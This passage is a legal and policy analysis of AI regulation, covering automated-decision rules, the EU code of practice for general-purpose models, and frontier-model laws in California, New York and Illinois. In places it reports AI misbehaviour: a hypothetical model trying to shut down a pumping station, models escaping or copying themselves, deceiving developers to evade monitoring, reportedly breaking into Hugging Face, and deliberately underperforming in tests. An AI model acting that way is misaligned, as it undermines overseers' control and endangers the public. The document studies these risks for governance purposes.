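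California's rules on automated decisions do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This encourages employers to train their reviewers and give them time, but it also encourages false claims of doing so. A recruiter who approves 200 rankings in an hour is probably not analysing them, but the agency would need the employer's records to prove it.

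An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. Business groups criticized the drafts, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its powers and intruding on the legislature's. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Companies therefore don't have to assess every tool that helps an employee, but the rules also leave out the common arrangement in which software ranks applicants and a recruiter mostly follows the ranking.

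Colorado's new law would cover that recruiter. It applies if the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking candidates. Industry groups want a higher threshold. In its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

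Weiser's office proposed the opposite presumption in its revised draft rules of 6 October 2026. Software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision was consistent with it. The company can rebut this, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. Because a skilled reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool, the Chamber argues, the rule would penalise accuracy and discourage human review.

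Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the presumption puts the burden on the party that has the evidence. The employer can keep notes on how the recruiter reached a conclusion, which an applicant cannot know. Without the presumption, almost any company could say that its staff would have decided the same way. The consequences of a wrong presumption are modest, since the new law mostly requires notices and explanations.

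Crenshaw also complains that companies will get the final rules only shortly before they must comply, and asks for at least twelve months. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules. Weiser must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

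## The EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models

The rules described so far mostly apply to a particular use of AI, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Companies may build a general-purpose model into thousands of products, so a dangerous flaw in it can spread much further than a flaw in one hiring tool. Article 55 of the AI Act therefore gives the providers of the most capable models duties of their own, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these providers to:

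- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against cyberattacks

A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model is one of these models if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise companies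 to estimate the amount of computation before the main training run starts, since they plan their computing budgets in advance.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a risk under control still needs managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

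Article 55 sets no deadlines in days and prescribes no form for the assessment. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025, specifies both and sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it complies with Article 55, although signing is not conclusive proof. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

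### The Framework

A signatory first writes a Framework, its general policy for assessing and limiting systemic risks across its models (Measure 1.1). In it, the company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous. For example, one tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can find new flaws in widely used software without human help. For each risk, the company must define at least one tier that the model has not reached.

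The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. An investigator could later compare that forecast with what happened and ask whether the company had the safeguards ready in time.

The Framework must also explain who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. One way to satisfy the code is, among other things, to have the risks monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing up these responsibilities.

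The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. The four-week deadline will usually come first, because notification often comes before training. The company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it (Measure 1.4).

Every 12 months from the model's release, the company must assess whether its Framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it (Measure 1.3). It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been, or will be, materially undermined. A serious incident or near miss counts as such grounds if it probably indicates that a model's risks are unacceptable. The assessment must list each time the company departed from the Framework and explain why. Few of the other regimes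 require a company to record its own breaches, and an investigator would probably ask for this list first.

### From light tests to a full assessment

Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it sets in the Framework (Measure 1.2). A trigger point may be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or wider access to the model. For example, a company might run an automated set of questions about dangerous chemistry each time it doubles the computation used for training. The lighter tests do not have to meet the code's full scientific standards, but their results may show that the company needs to investigate further.

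The full assessment, which the company must complete before it places the model on the market, has four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to public mental health.
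2. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company compares its findings with the criteria in its Framework. It adds a safety margin, because tests may understate what a model can do and users may get round the safeguards.
4. **If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again.** The company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only once it judges the risks acceptable.

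The testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model would. They need access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so once its safeguards are removed. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the company cannot find qualified ones despite an early search.

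A company can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The newer model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences that would materially raise it. The exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that the company has already assessed. But a model released before the code's publication can also serve as the reference, even if it never went through a full assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

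The provider of a general-purpose model decides what risk is acceptable, as the provider of a CV-ranking tool does under Article 9. Unlike that provider, it must send its reasoning to an authority without being asked.

### The Model Report

The company sets out its reasoning in a Model Report, which describes the model and its versions, the risks, the test results and the safeguards (Commitment 7). It must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable.

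The code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release, so the company could release a model on the same day that officials open its report of several hundred pages. The report mainly gives the AI Office a record of the company's reasoning from before anything went wrong.

Two requirements make that record more useful than a general assurance. The company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). For example, if the company justifies a release on the grounds that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help, a later test showing that the model can would undermine that justification. The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use them to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly designed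 test.

The report also covers the company's plans to develop the model over the next six months. Describing a change in advance does not remove the need for a new assessment, though it often can for a high-risk system.

### When the company must update the report

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). The code gives five examples of such grounds:

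- one of the conditions that the company named in the report has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways
- serious incidents or near misses have occurred involving the model or a similar one
- new developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate

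Several of these can arise while the model stays the same, so the code would cover a case like the outbreak in Ferrario's hospital example, provided the company noticed the change.

The deadline depends on what prompted the update:

| What happens | What the company must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a deliberate change that materially undermines the justification | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
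| Another ground arises, such as an incident | Full assessment and updated Model Report | "A reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of it |
| Six months pass, if the model is among its most capable on the market | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Six months after the last report |
| Twelve months pass, or something undermines the Framework | Framework assessment | 12 months, or sooner |

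A full assessment can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Each updated report must have a date, a version number and a log of what changed and why. The company must give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it.

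The rule on deliberate changes is stricter than any of the American rules on automated decisions, but it applies only if the change materially undermines the justification, and the company decides whether it does. A company that wanted to release a new feature quickly could persuade itself that the feature was immaterial. The AI Office might discover this only by testing the model or asking about it.

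### What near misses add

Suppose a model that controls software at a water company tries to shut down a pumping station, but an engineer stops it in time. Nobody goes without water, so this is a near miss rather than a serious incident, but the company has learned something about the model that its tests may not have shown.

Under the code, the company must take near misses into account when it identifies risks. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the Model Report or reviewing the Framework early, but the code does not require a separate report for each one. If a serious incident follows, the company must also report any connected patterns in its monitoring data, including near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of the engineer's intervention only if the company updates the Model Report or a serious incident follows.

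These duties extend beyond the company's own products because they also refer to "similar" models, which may belong to a competitor. A model counts as similar if the company assumes, from the information it has, that the model has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. If one developer's model escapes from a test environment, every signatory with a similar model may need to check whether its own justification still holds. The rule would work better if companies heard about each other's near misses, but the code doesn't require them to share these.

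### When another company modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model through everything its provider does to it after the main training run starts, including later fine-tuning. A provider that heavily upgrades its model must therefore reassess it under the update rules above. The Commission also gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, and applies that deadline to the model's whole life. A company that built its latest version on a model it released before the 2025 date might therefore also have until 2027.

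A company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that this threshold does not apply to the original provider's own changes.

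If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A drug company that fine-tunes the model on research papers with 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of the original amount, does not become a provider. A software company that trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider and must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the duties in Article 55.

If the modifier does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example, a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become a provider only if it did not know the original figure. Developers who keep their training figures secret may therefore create legal duties for their customers.

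The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It uses computation because a company can measure it, whereas "significant change" would leave thousands of businesses unsure whether the rules applied to them. But computation is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a modifier who did this with far less than a third of the original computation would normally have no duties under Article 55. The code partly closes this gap by requiring the original provider's safeguards to withstand such attacks, taking into account how it releases the model. This requirement is demanding for a model that anyone can download, because the provider cannot withdraw copies that other people already have.

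### Reporting a serious incident

Commitment 9 covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to the harms listed for high-risk systems, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including those in which an intruder steals its weights (the numbers learned in training) or the model copies itself to an outside system.

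A signatory has to look for incidents outside its own logs, in places such as police reports, the media and research papers. It must also tell users and business customers how to report them. For each incident, it records:

- when the incident started and ended, what harm it did and to whom
- the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done or will do, and what it recommends that the authorities do
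- the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed
- any related patterns from monitoring

The initial report covers everything except the root cause and the patterns. Its deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
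| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, though exceptional circumstances can excuse a late report. The company must report even if it only suspects that the model caused the harm, provided this is reasonably likely. Most of these deadlines match those for high-risk systems, but the company has 15 days to report a widespread breach of fundamental rights, compared with two days for the provider of a high-risk system.

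The company must send the AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code sets no deadline for resolving an incident. The company must keep the records for at least five years from the date of the records or the date of the incident, whichever is later.

One of the code's recitals states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This should reassure companies that fear a report will count as a confession, but a court could probably still rely on the facts in the report, so a company's lawyers might still prefer cautious wording. According to the same recital, companies must keep track of information before anything goes wrong because the evidence may be scattered across several systems or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

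### One model from release to a closed incident

Suppose a company learns in January 2027 that an extended training run will take a model past the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and notifies the Commission on 19 January. It releases the model, its first above the threshold, on 2 March. In June it gives the model tools to browse the web and run code. On 30 August an intruder copies the weights, and the company discovers the theft a week later.

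| Date | What happens | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2027 | The company approves its Framework | Last possible day |
| 23 February | The AI Office gets the Framework | Last possible day |
| 2 March | The model goes on the market | Full assessment complete, and a full or interim Model Report with the AI Office |
| 23 March | The AI Office gets the full Model Report | Last possible day if the company sent an interim version |
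| 11 June | The company approves an updated Model Report | New full assessment complete |
| 15 June | The upgrade goes on the market | Allowed, because the assessment is complete |
| 18 June | The AI Office gets the updated Model Report | Last possible day |
| 6 September | The company discovers the theft | The five days begin |
| 10 September | The company sends its initial incident report | Due by 11 September |
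| 8 October and 5 November | The company sends intermediate reports | Due at least every four weeks |
| 15 November | The company resolves the incident | The 60 days begin |
| 14 January 2028 | The company sends its final report | Last possible day |

The company has to assess the new tools before it releases them, but the AI Office may not read the assessment until three days after the public starts using them. The company has five days to report the theft, counted from its discovery on 6 September rather than from the theft itself a week earlier. A company with weaker monitoring might have taken months to notice the theft and still met the deadline.

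The theft also casts doubt on the Model Report and the Framework, because both describe how the company protects its weights. The company should bring forward the Framework review, otherwise due by 2 March 2028, and update the Model Report within a reasonable time. If it delayed, the next six-monthly report would be due by 18 December 2027.

On 15 November the stolen copy of the model may still be in use and could still endanger people. The company can call the incident resolved anyway, and so end its monthly reports, because the code requires it to take measures to assess and reduce the related risks but to put the harm right only "if possible".

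### Who sees the records

The AI Office sees much more than the public does. Signatories must give it their Frameworks and Model Reports without redactions, except where a national security law requires redactions in a Model Report. The AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

The code requires companies to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, including high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2). Companies can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code does not require them to publish incident reports, so somebody harmed by a model might never learn that the company had reported the incident.

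There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help someone who wanted one. That argument applies to the methods, but it is less convincing for the fact that an incident happened or the number of near misses. A regulator could publish yearly totals without revealing dangerous information.

Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

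### Signatories and the AI Office's powers

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it may reduce their fines for commitments they have carried out. Companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps, so the code may influence even companies that refused to sign it.

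In the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now:

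- demand documents and information (Article 91)
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code (Article 92)
- require a provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93)

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fines also cover failures to report incidents, whereas for most high-risk systems the member states set the penalties for such failures.

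The code is voluntary, and the Act requires only that companies report incidents without undue delay, so missing a deadline in the code is not automatically an offence. If a signatory took three weeks to report the theft of its model's weights, the Commission would have to show that the delay breached the Act. The company would find the delay difficult to defend, because it had promised to report within five days.

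The AI Office also needs information to decide what to investigate. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on these models. It is less clear how far the Office's powers reach inside a company, though Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models never released publicly.

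Christoph considers the AI Office badly understaffed and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly define what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, without having to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible. The code already requires signatories to justify their criteria and describe how they decided to proceed, which partly answers her criticism as far as the AI Office is concerned. But each company can organise its reasons differently, and a common list would help officials see when one company had stopped testing at a point where another carried on.

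### Whether the updates are too frequent

A developer can object that the code requires too many updates. Companies often give their models new tools or further training, and any of these changes might be material. If most evaluations need 20 business days, a company that made a material change every month would never finish testing. Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and the Commission accepts that their methods may at first be inconsistent. Writing reports also takes time that safety teams could use to make models safer.

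The six-monthly rule is particularly open to this objection. A company is excused if the model has not changed since the last report, but the word "materially" does not appear in the exception. On a literal reading, even a trivial improvement in the model's capabilities would require another full assessment, unless another exception applies.

The drafters explain in the code's recitals that companies have to assess a model continuously because its capabilities and risks keep changing after release. To limit the work, they let companies reuse earlier results, match the level of detail to the risk and claim the exemptions for similarly safe models. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters describe difficult trade-offs and several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They assumed that only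 about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and urged the Commission to update the threshold before it covered hundreds of less advanced models. They also recommended reviewing the code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies could plan ahead.

The drafters have the stronger argument on deliberate changes, because a developer chooses when to release an upgrade and can schedule the testing first. The six-monthly rule could reasonably exempt trivial changes, but abolishing it would be a mistake, because it is the only fixed limit on how long a Model Report can stay out of date after an incident or a near miss. Without it, the company would only have to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", and would be the first to judge how long that is.

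## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

Outside the EU, the main rules for the most capable models come from three American states. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents. The states mostly let each company decide what to promise in its framework. The first dispute under California's law, in February 2026, was over what one of those promises meant.

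### Who and what California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it.

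Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

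- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside this definition, however many of them died.

### The framework and the transparency report

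A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on its website. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, the response to incidents and the risks of internal use. The law sets no minimum for any of these. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection writes that the bill "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

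The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the revised framework on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the safety document that many companies already publish with a new model.

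The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. SB 53 does not define the term, but requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. The EU's high-risk rules do give providers a common test, though it is hard to apply.

The deadline for these reports addresses a problem from 2025, when developers published some of them late or not at all. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published that month, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but its model card is dated 20 August. Under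 SB 53, a report on a covered model is due by the day of release. A developer that calls a release experimental must still meet this deadline unless it shares the model primarily for development or evaluation.

SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. A developer that rarely assessed its internal models would have little to send, but its framework must still explain how it handles catastrophic risk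 from internal use.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The definition has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury". The theft alone is not enough. In the earlier EU example, the company had five days to report stolen weights, but in California it would have nothing to report under this part unless somebody was hurt.
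2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The natural reading is that this means a disaster on the scale described above.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." SB 53 does not define loss of control. If a model escaped and damaged another company's computers without hurting anyone, this part would not apply, which became important after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.
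4. A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count. Without that exception, developers would have a reason not to run the tests.

Only the part on deception can apply before anyone is harmed, and even then the company has to judge whether the risk has materially increased. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of the other categories to actual harm in response to the bill's opponents. SB 53's whistleblower section still has a wider definition, which includes thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not extend the duty to report.

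The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the event involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas the EU code requires signatories to identify the root cause and send further reports until they close the case. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised totals, but individual reports are exempt from public records requests.

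### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances does not break these rules.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failures to follow the framework. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. For a company just large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under this part of SB 53, even if they break the law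 by failing to report a deadly incident.

An employee responsible for assessing or managing these risks may tell the Attorney General about violations or serious dangers to the public, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Employee reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a developer has broken a promise, because SB 53 requires no outside inspection.

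### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal scale. A model rated "high" could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish.

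OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind the rating, commits the company not to deploy such models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes another passage of the framework that requires "robust and effective safeguards" before deployment.

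OpenAI did introduce safeguards against misuse: it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required some users to verify their identity. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. These safeguards matter most inside the company, where a model may have access to valuable code and computers.

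The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for any model with a High cybersecurity rating and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process and had not shown this ability (Nolan, 2026).

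OpenAI had already given this reading on release day, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it "could give the impression" that High cybersecurity capability was enough to require the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it meant that the capability had to occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

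Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The critics' reading also predates the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary on the website LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating. But it said "probably", which gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity some support.

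Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card acknowledges that OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. The evidence it gives points both ways:

- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
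- US government testers found that it kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour, but also cases in which the model deliberately underperformed.

OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but assigned that rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out. For autonomy, it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement to conclude that the model fell short. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading of the framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove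 the model lacked autonomy, given that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI did have some protection in place, as it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months and believed the results showed a low tendency towards misalignment. But it checked the activity only after it had happened, and OpenAI states in the system card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. So if the critics' reading was right, OpenAI had largely conceded that it did not meet its own standard.

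A court would have to decide what the framework meant and whether OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. It might also have to decide which document counted as the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same figures as the statute, 50 deaths and $1 billion. An honest misreading would be a better defence to a charge over OpenAI's statements about compliance than to a charge of failing to comply with the framework, because SB 53 has a good-faith exception for the first but not the second.

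The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation seems to have followed, and California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI centres on a later incident. In July, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

On the public evidence, the critics have a strong case that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. SB 53 would have allowed it to amend the framework and publish its reasons. Instead, OpenAI explained the intended meaning on the day of release, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. It is less clear that this was a violation, because that depends on the wording and on internal evidence that only OpenAI has.

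### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

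The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), largely copies SB 53, with the same thresholds, the same definition of a critical safety incident and nearly the same rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is that developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. This makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

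New York will also have a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including rules that require companies to submit information after an incident or to send in their frameworks. Large developers will pay for the office's work. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add duties.

New York's final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

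### Illinois and the outside audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The details below follow the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the later, enrolled version and describes the same main duties.

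| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
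| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement to file before developing a model in the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

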